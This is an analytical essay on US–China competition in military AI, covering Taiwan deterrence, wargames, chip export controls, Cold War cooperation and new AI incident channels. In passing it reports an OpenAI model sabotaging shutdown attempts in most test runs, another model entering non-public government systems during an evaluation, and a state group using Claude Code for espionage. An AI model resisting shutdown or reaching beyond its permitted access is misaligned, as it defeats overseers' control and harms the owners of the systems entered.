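Xi Jinping may already have a great deal to lose from a failed invasion of Taiwan, as researchers from the German Marshall Fund argue in Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026). Beijing also has more reason to keep the peace if it doesn't expect to lose Taiwan for good. Responsible Statecraft (2023), the Quincy Institute's magazine, argued that China would probably attack only if provoked, for example if Washington sent combat troops to the island or gave up its One China policy, under which it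 does not recognise Taiwan as a separate country. Military strength and political reassurance can therefore both help deter an attack, and a government that offers no reassurance needs more military strength.

A build-up meant to prevent a war could also start one. An attacker that sees the new weapons coming can attack now, for an expected gain of 20, or wait until they arrive and gain nothing. It therefore has a reason to attack now. Political scientists call a war started for this reason a preventive war.

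The war Japan began by attacking Pearl Harbor in 1941 was partly of this kind. American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could not match, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. The United States had also cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse if they waited.

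China has a reason to strike first only if an attack would benefit it today and it expects its chance of success to fall. If that chance is already below 37.5 percent, it should not attack now or later. It can also wait if it expects its own build-up to improve its chances, or if it values peace highly enough.

The Pentagon's Replicator drone programme was a small test. Hicks and Sherman write that they saw deterrence value in telling potential adversaries what they intended and when the drones would arrive, while keeping the details secret. In effect, they gave Beijing 18 to 24 months' notice, and China did not attack. But the programme was probably too small to provoke or deter a war. It cost only about $500 million a year, and by its deadline the Pentagon reportedly had hundreds of drones instead of the promised thousands.

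Near the end of her term, Hicks said that American activities and messages should maintain deterrence, "not needlessly provoke Beijing into starting a war", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*. Hartung fears that faith in new technology will wrongly convince Americans they can beat a nuclear-armed China. An American president who believed that might take risks over Taiwan that a more doubtful one would avoid.

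### Taiwan wargames

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), the best-known public wargame on Taiwan, ran 24 simulations of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. In most scenarios, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its autonomy. But American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of troops, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the war ruined Taiwan's economy.

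CSIS's account of these games emphasises long-range anti-ship missiles, Taiwan's ground forces and access to bases in Japan. A lead in AI did not decide the outcome. Surface ships proved very vulnerable, and most of the allies' aircraft losses happened on the ground. When Taiwan had to fight alone, it lost. An American decision to fight and Japanese permission to use the bases therefore seem to matter more than which side has the better AI.

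These results don't give a probability that can be used in the attacker's calculation, because the designers chose how many times to play each scenario and wanted to explore the pessimistic ones. They also did this work before the war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do in very large numbers.

AI plays a bigger part in other war games. In 2020 the US Air Force and the research organisation RAND ran a simulation in which swarms of autonomous drones could be decisive in defeating an invasion, according to Asia Times' *Only Pyrrhic victories in a Taiwan war* (2023). The United States won, but with terrible losses. The article adds that cyberattacks and limited bandwidth might keep the swarms from working so well in a real war.

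In a more recent game from the Mitchell Institute, players compared two versions of a future US Air Force, and all preferred the one with fewer fighters but more bombers, drone wingmen and command aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*). The result is weak evidence for the drones alone, because the preferred force had several other advantages. The institute belongs to the association that publishes the magazine and campaigns for a stronger air force.

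The American plan to use drones against an invasion of Taiwan is less ambitious than much of the talk about superiority. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would make Chinese forces miserable for a month while the rest of his forces got ready. Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, reports that new technologies could give the United States an advantage there. A month's delay would be very valuable, but it requires enough drones in the right place, which isn't the same as having better AI than China.

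China could also choose a blockade instead of an invasion. CSIS's *Report Launch* for a second wargame, which its researchers played 26 times, describes a blockade that begins with Chinese coastguards and maritime militia boarding merchant ships. A swarm that can sink landing craft is of little use against boarding parties unless the United States is willing to fire first.

The fighting might not stay near Taiwan, either. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on an exercise that CSIS ran for members of Congress in July 2026, in which China carried out AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. If Beijing thought that power cuts in the United States would keep Americans out of the war, an American lead in drones would not deter it.

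### How long an advantage lasts

Ukraine offers the best evidence that AI and drones can change a war. According to Charles Ferguson, drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 of them a day. It relies heavily on AI to pick out targets, almost in real time, from satellite images, drone video and hacked security cameras. Ferguson bases some of his claims on Ukrainian officials' figures, and one on a private remark from an investor in the country's arms industry, so his account may be too optimistic. But Ukraine has held off Russia for years with a much smaller army and economy, and drones are a large part of the reason.

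The same war suggests that no particular advantage lasts long. Ferguson writes that Ukrainian manufacturers work directly with front-line units and change their products within weeks. Hicks and Sherman recall that Ukraine, Russia and Iran had just begun to scale up drone production in the summer of 2023, but by 2026 all three were widely known to make tens of thousands a month routinely. Russia and Iran did this in three years under heavy sanctions, so China could certainly copy a successful American drone.

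The United States isn't ahead in numbers of drones. Its "drone dominance" plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, a number Ukraine makes in 15 to 30 days. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million in 2026. Most of those are presumably civilian and would not survive jamming in a war, but China has the factories and the parts. Hartung cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found small American drones were so expensive and unreliable in Ukraine that the Ukrainians bought Chinese ones instead.

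Skill probably spreads more slowly than hardware. China has not fought a war since 1979, and Ferguson thinks it is badly short of the combat data needed to train military AI. The United States has more combat experience and could get Ukraine's data through a closer partnership. This advantage fits Paul Scharre's description of an adoption competition better than the idea of a technological lead. An army that can update its software every month with lessons from recent fighting may keep an edge for years, even if the enemy copies every drone it captures.

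Not all lessons from Ukraine apply to Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, much too far for most of the small drones soldiers use in trenches. Taiwan's defenders could store thousands of them near the beaches before a war, while an invader would have to bring its own across by ship.

### The gap in AI models

NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* gave China a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. More than five years later, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Ferguson says China is approaching parity, whereas Dodge and Hochberg say it is behind in both the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware to run them. The two descriptions differ little if the gap is a matter of months.

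How much those months matter depends on the military use. They matter little for a drone recognising a ship, which software could do years ago, but much more for cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. A country that had such a model first could repair its own systems, or break into its rival's, before the rival caught up.

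However, the country that is behind can sometimes use the leader's models. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude Code do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. They also think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained a leading model on the outputs of Western models.

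### What export controls have achieved

The United States has tried to widen the gap by limiting China's access to chips. The NSCAI wanted the country to stay "two generations ahead" in chipmaking. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Three weeks later the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

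Sullivan calls the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a few sensitive technologies and ordinary trade in most other things. The chips matter because they provide the computing power needed to train advanced AI, which he expects to speed up progress in science and military power.

The controls have made AI development harder in China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably also contributed to the large American lead in computing capacity, though American companies' heavier spending on data centres is part of the reason too.

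The fence has holes in it. Dodge and Hochberg list several:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The men had allegedly misled the American manufacturers about where the servers were going.
- Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, which let them rent computing power without owning the hardware.
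- After OpenAI stopped serving China directly, customers there could still reach its models through Microsoft's cloud.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose at the end of the paper that Claude largely wrote the part with these examples, but the examples come from press reports and a criminal case. Washington has also loosened its export controls itself. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than any it could sell there before.

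Critics say the controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it well before the controls. He is right about the timing, since China set up its first national chip fund in 2014. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and those sales help Chinese chipmakers improve. Ferguson calls the controls a long-standing failure and blames American and European companies for undermining them.

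No one can observe what Chinese AI would look like without the controls, but they have probably slowed China somewhat less than their designers hoped, and mainly in areas that need large data centres. They do little to stop a drone from finding its target, because they are aimed at expensive chips and, as Ferguson himself points out, cheap chips can now put powerful AI in every drone.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies has a half-life of 5 to 10 years. If so, it will be half as strong by some point between 2031 and 2036, and at most about a fifth of it will remain by 2049, the year in Hicks's speech. The controls may also make a war less damaging for China. An invasion that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China badly as long as Chinese companies depend on their chips, but the fewer of those chips China can buy, the less it would lose.

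### Would China return restraint?

Advocates of a lead have their strongest evidence on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gave three reasons for rejecting a global ban. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to read a weapon's code at short notice, which states were unlikely to allow. And Russia or China would probably not keep their commitments, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law.

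China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One criterion, for instance, is that nobody can switch the weapon off once it has started. The United States and China could both accept such a ban without giving up anything.

Dodge and Hochberg make a less complete case that China would cheat on a better agreement. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control, but for China they rely mainly on its conduct in trade agreements. A country that cheats on tariffs may well keep a promise that protects it from an accidental war. Their view of verification is also a little too absolute. They want Washington to deny China physical chips, cloud access and even chips already in use. A government that could track chips well enough to do that could probably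 also check a limit on very large data centres, though checking the software in 10,000 drones would be far harder.

The commissioners made an exception for nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They accepted that nobody could verify such promises but still thought them stabilising, because countries have less reason to automate their own launch decisions if they trust others not to. This is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as the commissioners called it, because neither side gains by being the only one to automate its launch decisions.

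Chinese participants in unofficial talks were hesitant at the time about promising to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Xi made that commitment jointly with Biden in November 2024. The claim that China would not return restraint is therefore too broad. Beijing has accepted a limit that required little sacrifice and lowered a danger to both countries. But nothing suggests that it would give up weapons it might need in a battle for Taiwan, and the United States has not offered to give up its own.

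The commission described the dangers of the race much as a critic might. It warned that competition could push states to field untested systems, and that faster, more automated warfare would leave less time to calm a crisis. It recommended a dialogue with China on how AI could cause escalation, and another on science and technology to find joint work on climate change and natural disasters. But it ruled out joining any binding ban on autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes. The commission thought the United States could try to win the competition and still cooperate with China.

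### Bargaining power and time for safety

Sullivan argues that greater technological capacity gives the United States more leverage to secure agreements on managing risk. Supporters of this idea often cite NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate with Moscow over them.

A lead in AI gives a government useful leverage in negotiations only if it is willing to offer something in exchange for an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg regard international agreements on AI as a diversion at best, and Ferguson thinks it would be unwise to exchange export controls for a safety treaty. On their view, the United States should never offer any part of its lead, so the lead can't help it secure an agreement. Sullivan does want agreements, but he too describes the chip controls as an advantage that Washington should not surrender, and it is unclear what he would offer.

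Recent events don't clearly support him either. If ChinaFile is right that American officials agreed to talks on AI guardrails in May 2026 because they were afraid of Mythos, then America's lead made Washington want an agreement but didn't put pressure on Beijing.

A lead could also give a country time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued. A country that is six months ahead can spend four months testing its systems and still be two months ahead. This works only if the leader slows down, and such a delay is possible only once, because it uses up most of the lead.

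Supporters of this argument have not been keen to slow down. Ferguson reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement and called for a pause, which Ferguson considered unwise. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They find this alarming and say it makes controlling the spread of such AI very important, but they end by recommending the greatest possible speed. Anyone who recommends that can't also count extra safety as a benefit of the lead.

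Sullivan's version is more consistent. He argues that safety testing speeds up adoption, because officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. This is plausible for a military, where one drone that attacks its own side can set a programme back by years. His argument also supports testing whether or not the United States is ahead.

### Enough to defeat an attack, or more?

Advocates of a lead differ widely on how large it should be. Sullivan wants large numbers of cheap drones, uncrewed boats and sensors, which would inflict unacceptable losses on an attacker. Dodge and Hochberg want "overmatch" and "escalation dominance", the ability to keep the advantage at any level of violence an enemy might choose.

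In the attacker's calculation, an attack brings an expected loss once the chance of success falls below 37.5 percent. Cutting that chance from 30 to 10 percent raises the expected loss from 12 to 44, but the attacker is already deterred at 30 percent. Stopping an invasion is also easier than carrying one out. Ukraine has almost no navy, but by its own count it had sunk or disabled about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet by early 2024.

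The best reason to want more than the minimum is that the attacker may misjudge its chances. If the true chance of success is 30 percent and Beijing believes it is 40, an attack looks worth 40 − 36 = 4, and war breaks out even though the defence was good enough. To be safe against a mistake of ten percentage points, the defender has to bring the true chance below 27.5 percent. Military AI makes such mistakes more likely because software is hard to observe from outside. The United States can respond by building a bigger margin or by revealing more of what it has, which is cheaper. Hicks and her colleagues had to weigh the benefit of revealing more against the risk that China would copy it.

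Too large a lead is also dangerous. China may tolerate American weapons that can sink its landing ships, but weapons that could find its nuclear missile trucks and submarines would raise the fear term in Richardson's model and push Beijing towards launching on warning. Such a lead could make an invasion of Taiwan less likely but increase the risk that a war over the island would turn nuclear.

The forces that did well in the CSIS games are mostly the less threatening kind. Anti-ship missiles, stronger aircraft shelters and Taiwanese soldiers near the beaches can't conquer any part of China, and neither can short-range drones stored on Taiwan. AI can make many of these work better, but none of them needs the most advanced model in the world. The United States could fund them without trying to hold back Chinese AI in general.

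The capability needed to deter an invasion changes from year to year. If Ukrainian units have to change their drones every few weeks, a defence that would have stopped an invasion in 2026 might fail in 2028. The United States and Taiwan therefore have to keep improving as fast as China does, even if they don't need to be far ahead. Critics who want less spending on military AI have to explain how Taiwan would keep up.

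A real lead seems most worth having in cyber operations. A few months' advantage in finding software flaws could decide whether Taiwan's communications survive the first day of a war. The United States could also use most of that advantage to repair American and Taiwanese systems before anyone attacks them, which would give China no new reason to fear for its submarines.

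## Cooperation between rivals that keep arming

If the United States has to keep improving its weapons to defend Taiwan, it can't wait for the arms race to end before cooperating with China. The Cold War is the best evidence on whether rivals can cooperate while they keep arming. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to use against each other, yet they tested a polio vaccine together and helped to wipe out smallpox.

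### Polio and smallpox

In the mid-1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin had a new oral polio vaccine, made from weakened live virus, but no good place to test it on a large scale. Millions of American children had just received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, which made them unsuitable for a trial. The Soviet Union had growing polio epidemics and few vaccinated children. Soviet virologists visited Sabin in January 1956, he went to the Soviet Union that summer, and the Soviet scientists later received his virus strains. By the end of 1960 Soviet doctors had given the vaccine to about 77 million people. Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, checked the trials for WHO and found them reliable, which helped persuade American regulators to license the vaccine in 1961 and 1962.

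The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to more than 18,000 in 1960, with no visible effect on the vaccine work. Stalin's death in 1953 mattered far more, because his successors let scientists travel. The project was also easy to separate from the military rivalry. Each side had something the other lacked, the vaccine gave away no military secrets, and a few scientists could do most of the work once their governments allowed it.

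Eradicating smallpox took longer and involved many more countries. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate the disease. The campaign received substantial funding only in 1967, under an American director, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine in all, and the United States supplied money and staff, especially in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Between 1967 and 1977, the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled, and the two superpowers backed opposite sides in Vietnam.

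Competition for prestige probably helped. The Soviet Union had only recently returned to WHO after boycotting it for years, and the United States was already the main backer of a campaign against malaria, so Moscow had a reason to want a cause of its own. But countries can compete for prestige without building missiles, and the missiles seem to have made no difference.

The campaign also required very little trust. Laboratories working with WHO could test the vaccine that Soviet factories shipped, and no American needed to enter a Soviet institute. That was fortunate because the Soviet Union was secretly violating a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later described a programme that produced tonnes of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. Eradication was still clearly worth it, since smallpox had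 been killing perhaps two million people a year, but it also ended routine vaccination, which made the Soviet weapon more dangerous. Watching for new epidemics needs more openness, because another country's scientists have to see samples and case counts while the outbreak is still embarrassing to the government reporting it.

Some American–Soviet exchanges did break down. In 1980 Jimmy Carter cut back scientific and cultural contacts after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint meetings over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Both were responses to political events rather than new weapons, as was China's suspension of climate talks in 2022.

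The smallpox eradication programme survived such quarrels partly because both sides would have lost a lot by dropping it. A government that suspends a joint programme gives up its own share of the benefit. Suppose that share is worth 10, and suspension has a one-in-five chance of winning a concession worth 30. The expected gain is 6, less than the 10 given up, so a sensible government keeps the programme going. If its share is worth only 3, it does better by suspending. Eradication was valuable to both superpowers because the Soviet Union bordered Afghanistan, where smallpox was still spreading, and the United States spent large sums on vaccinating its own people against imported cases. In 2022, by contrast, the US–China climate working group had barely started, so Beijing gave up very little by suspending it.

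### Missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at the region, and offered to negotiate with Moscow over both sides' missiles. Eight years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. People who favour bargaining from strength have cited this episode ever since.

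At first the build-up did the opposite of what they claim. Talks that began in 1981 made little progress. In November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament approved the deployment, the Soviet delegation walked out, and the two sides didn't negotiate over nuclear weapons again until March 1985. That autumn was also one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, with the Petrov false alarm in September and a NATO exercise in November that some Soviet officers apparently feared was cover for a real attack.

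Gorbachev took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles include limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, a demand that had caused the Reykjavik summit to fail four months earlier. He had separated two issues within arms control, a form of compartmentalisation, and the two countries signed the treaty later that year.

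The new American missiles probably helped in the end, because without them NATO would have had nothing comparable to give up. But a different Soviet leader might have kept his missiles and lived with NATO's, as Gorbachev's predecessors were prepared to do. NATO also had to be willing to trade away the missiles it had just built.

The INF Treaty would be hard to copy for military AI. Both sides could count missiles and launchers, and inspectors watched factory gates in Utah and the Urals for years, but software can't be monitored that way. Even with inspections, the treaty didn't last. The United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations, and American officials had also complained that it didn't bind China.

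### The talks on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks specifically about AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Two months later Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing's September 2026 language about keeping AI under human control echoes this statement.

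After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to work on AI guardrails, officials moved the subject into the trade negotiations. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry said that round included the first AI dialogue held under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The next round is due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The leaders also agreed to prepare a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to a one-page Chinese statement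 with few details, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The meeting still went ahead, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In 2022 and 2023, new chip controls also came shortly before progress in climate talks.

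The two governments' accounts of these meetings differ in ways that matter:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Objected to American technology restrictions; wanted the UN to lead on AI governance |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and incident channel; AI must stay under human control |
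| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement that humans be involved in major military actions | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control; nothing on military use |

The wording chosen in September could affect what the U.S.-China dialogue covers. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but Chinese statements kept the ordinary term. If the channel covers only very advanced systems, either government could say that a drone with a simple targeting program falls outside it, even though such a drone is at least as likely as an advanced system to cause an incident in the Taiwan Strait.

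There is much less evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military AI than for the Lima statement. Both governments published the Lima wording, but the claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention armed forces or Trump's agreement. Xi may have said more in private. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

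It also isn't clear what Bessent thinks the leaders agreed to. In the interview, as AsiaOne reports it, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would rule out much of what the Pentagon wants to build, but the last would still let a general order an attack and leave every drone to pick its own targets. American policy on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so the United States would not have to change anything under the last version. Since nobody has published a text, it is safer to assume that the leaders agreed only to that version.

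Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no timetable or arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

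### The missing November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week later, the caption to an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for November (Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

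One possibility is that officials counted their conversations at the summit. The Straits Times had reported on 11 November that Bessent expected the AI dialogue to happen in Shenzhen. If that was the whole of it, the round was probably too short for technical work, and there was a lot of technical work to do. Chinese negotiators had run out of time in September and planned to take up specifics in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. It lists three subjects:

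- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they don't;
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

Bessent's list only partly overlapped with China's. He wanted to discuss testing advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appears in China's public summary.

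### What a confidence-building measure can do

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk that a misunderstanding or an accident escalates. The dialogue and the channel don't slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead, and they include no verification or enforcement.

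Such measures can work between hostile countries. In May 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, even though American mines were blocking North Vietnam's main port and had trapped Soviet ships inside. They promised, for example, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks on each other. The rules didn't limit the size of either fleet or cover submerged submarines. The navies kept meeting to review incidents even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because captains on both sides had nearly died in collisions and neither side would gain from another one.

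The record between the United States and China is worse. Their defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when an American jet shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call that day and Beijing refused. Chinese officials tend to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, whereas Americans see them as most useful during disputes. A new channel won't help if one side refuses calls in protest.

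Another difficulty with an incident channel for AI is that the side receiving a message has to decide whether to believe it. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Suppose an American model did this to a Chinese government network, and Beijing initially saw a 20 percent chance that it was a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would report 90 percent of real accidents but falsely claim an accident after 60 percent of attacks. Of every 100 such cases, Beijing would then hear "it was an accident" after 72 of the 80 real accidents and 12 of the 20 attacks, so the message would lower its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 20 to about 14 percent.

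| What Beijing receives | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| A message that it was an accident | 14% |
| The same message, with logs and a way to stop the model | About 1% |
| No message after a reasonable wait | 50% |

The third row assumes that an attacker would hand over such details only 5 percent of the time, because doing so would ruin the attack. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a channel without verification has limits. A bare assurance provides little evidence, so the channel would be much more useful if it carried details that an attacker would want to hide. Those details might also reveal how an American company monitors its models, which competitors tend to keep secret.

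The last row is a danger the channel itself creates. Once a channel exists, Beijing will expect a message, and silence that would otherwise mean nothing could make an accident look like an attack if a company takes a week to notice its model's escape. That is a strong reason to settle thresholds and deadlines in advance. Public statements so far don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents it covers or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, also fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

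The two governments may mean different things by risk. Lonergan notes that China worries about AI's effect on the Communist Party's security as well as on international security, and the preview of the November talks mentions deepfakes that damage social trust. American officials are unlikely to consider a chatbot insulting Xi a reportable incident. Both governments fear that software could make a nuclear crisis worse, so that would be the sensible place to start.

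Confidence-building measures can lower k, the fear term in Richardson's model, by giving each side less reason to assume the worst. They do not restrict weapons, which limits what they can achieve but also explains why Washington could announce a new channel and tighten chip rules within two months without contradicting itself.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The United States and China also take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

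Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with talks with Washington continuing alongside, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN agreement would require China to give up little if it used Beijing's very narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon.

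The most likely result is a text that bans weapons nobody wants and calls for human judgement over the rest. Delay makes a stricter agreement less likely, because both countries' armed forces are buying drones now and governments seldom agree to ban weapons they have just bought.

### Has any of this helped climate, health or poverty?

The AI talks have produced nothing public on climate change, pandemics or poverty. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Xi said cooperation had brought results on drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, and telephone and online fraud. The White House's September statement did include one item that affects the climate, a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The harm is very small, because China burns nearly 5 billion tonnes a year and might otherwise have bought that coal elsewhere, but the promise shows that emissions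 were a low priority.

Drug control comes closest to a public health success. In September the White House welcomed Chinese controls on two more of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. This cooperation came from linking drugs to trade. Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025 and halved them that November after Beijing promised tighter controls. Linking issues can therefore produce cooperation as well as destroy it, at least where one side badly wants something specific and the other can deliver it by regulation. The fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the controls, since overdoses had begun to fall before the tariffs.

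In November 2023 the United States and China issued the Sunnylands climate statement, a day before Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times and discussed AI each time, but not climate. Trump, unlike Biden, doesn't want to cooperate on climate. The chip controls alone didn't end the climate talks, and good relations on AI have not spread to other subjects by themselves.

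The simplest way to protect climate and health work would be for both governments to promise not to suspend it during other disputes. John Kerry hoped for something similar in 2021. Such a promise is easy to make, but a government angry enough to suspend climate talks would probably be angry enough to break it. At best, the side that broke it first might be embarrassed.

A narrow written agreement has done better. The two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024 after leaving out AI, and they could use the same method for methane measurement or vaccine trials. It wouldn't work as well for advanced biology, where useful and dangerous experiments look alike.

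International bodies can also protect cooperation between rivals. WHO made the smallpox campaign possible and later helped American experts get into China. The Pandemic Agreement could make sharing samples a routine duty rather than a favour to a rival. But the United States has left WHO and isn't part of the agreement, so for now these bodies mostly protect China's cooperation with other countries.

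American states could cooperate with China on some issues themselves. In the preview of the November talks, the California state senator Jerry McNerney suggests that California could build trust and institutions on AI first, because the federal government may move slowly. California has worked with Chinese authorities on climate for more than a decade, including while Trump was president. It also requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and negotiators could start from that law's definition of an incident. But a state can't issue visas, lift export controls or speak for the Pentagon, and California's memorandums with Beijing aren't legally binding.

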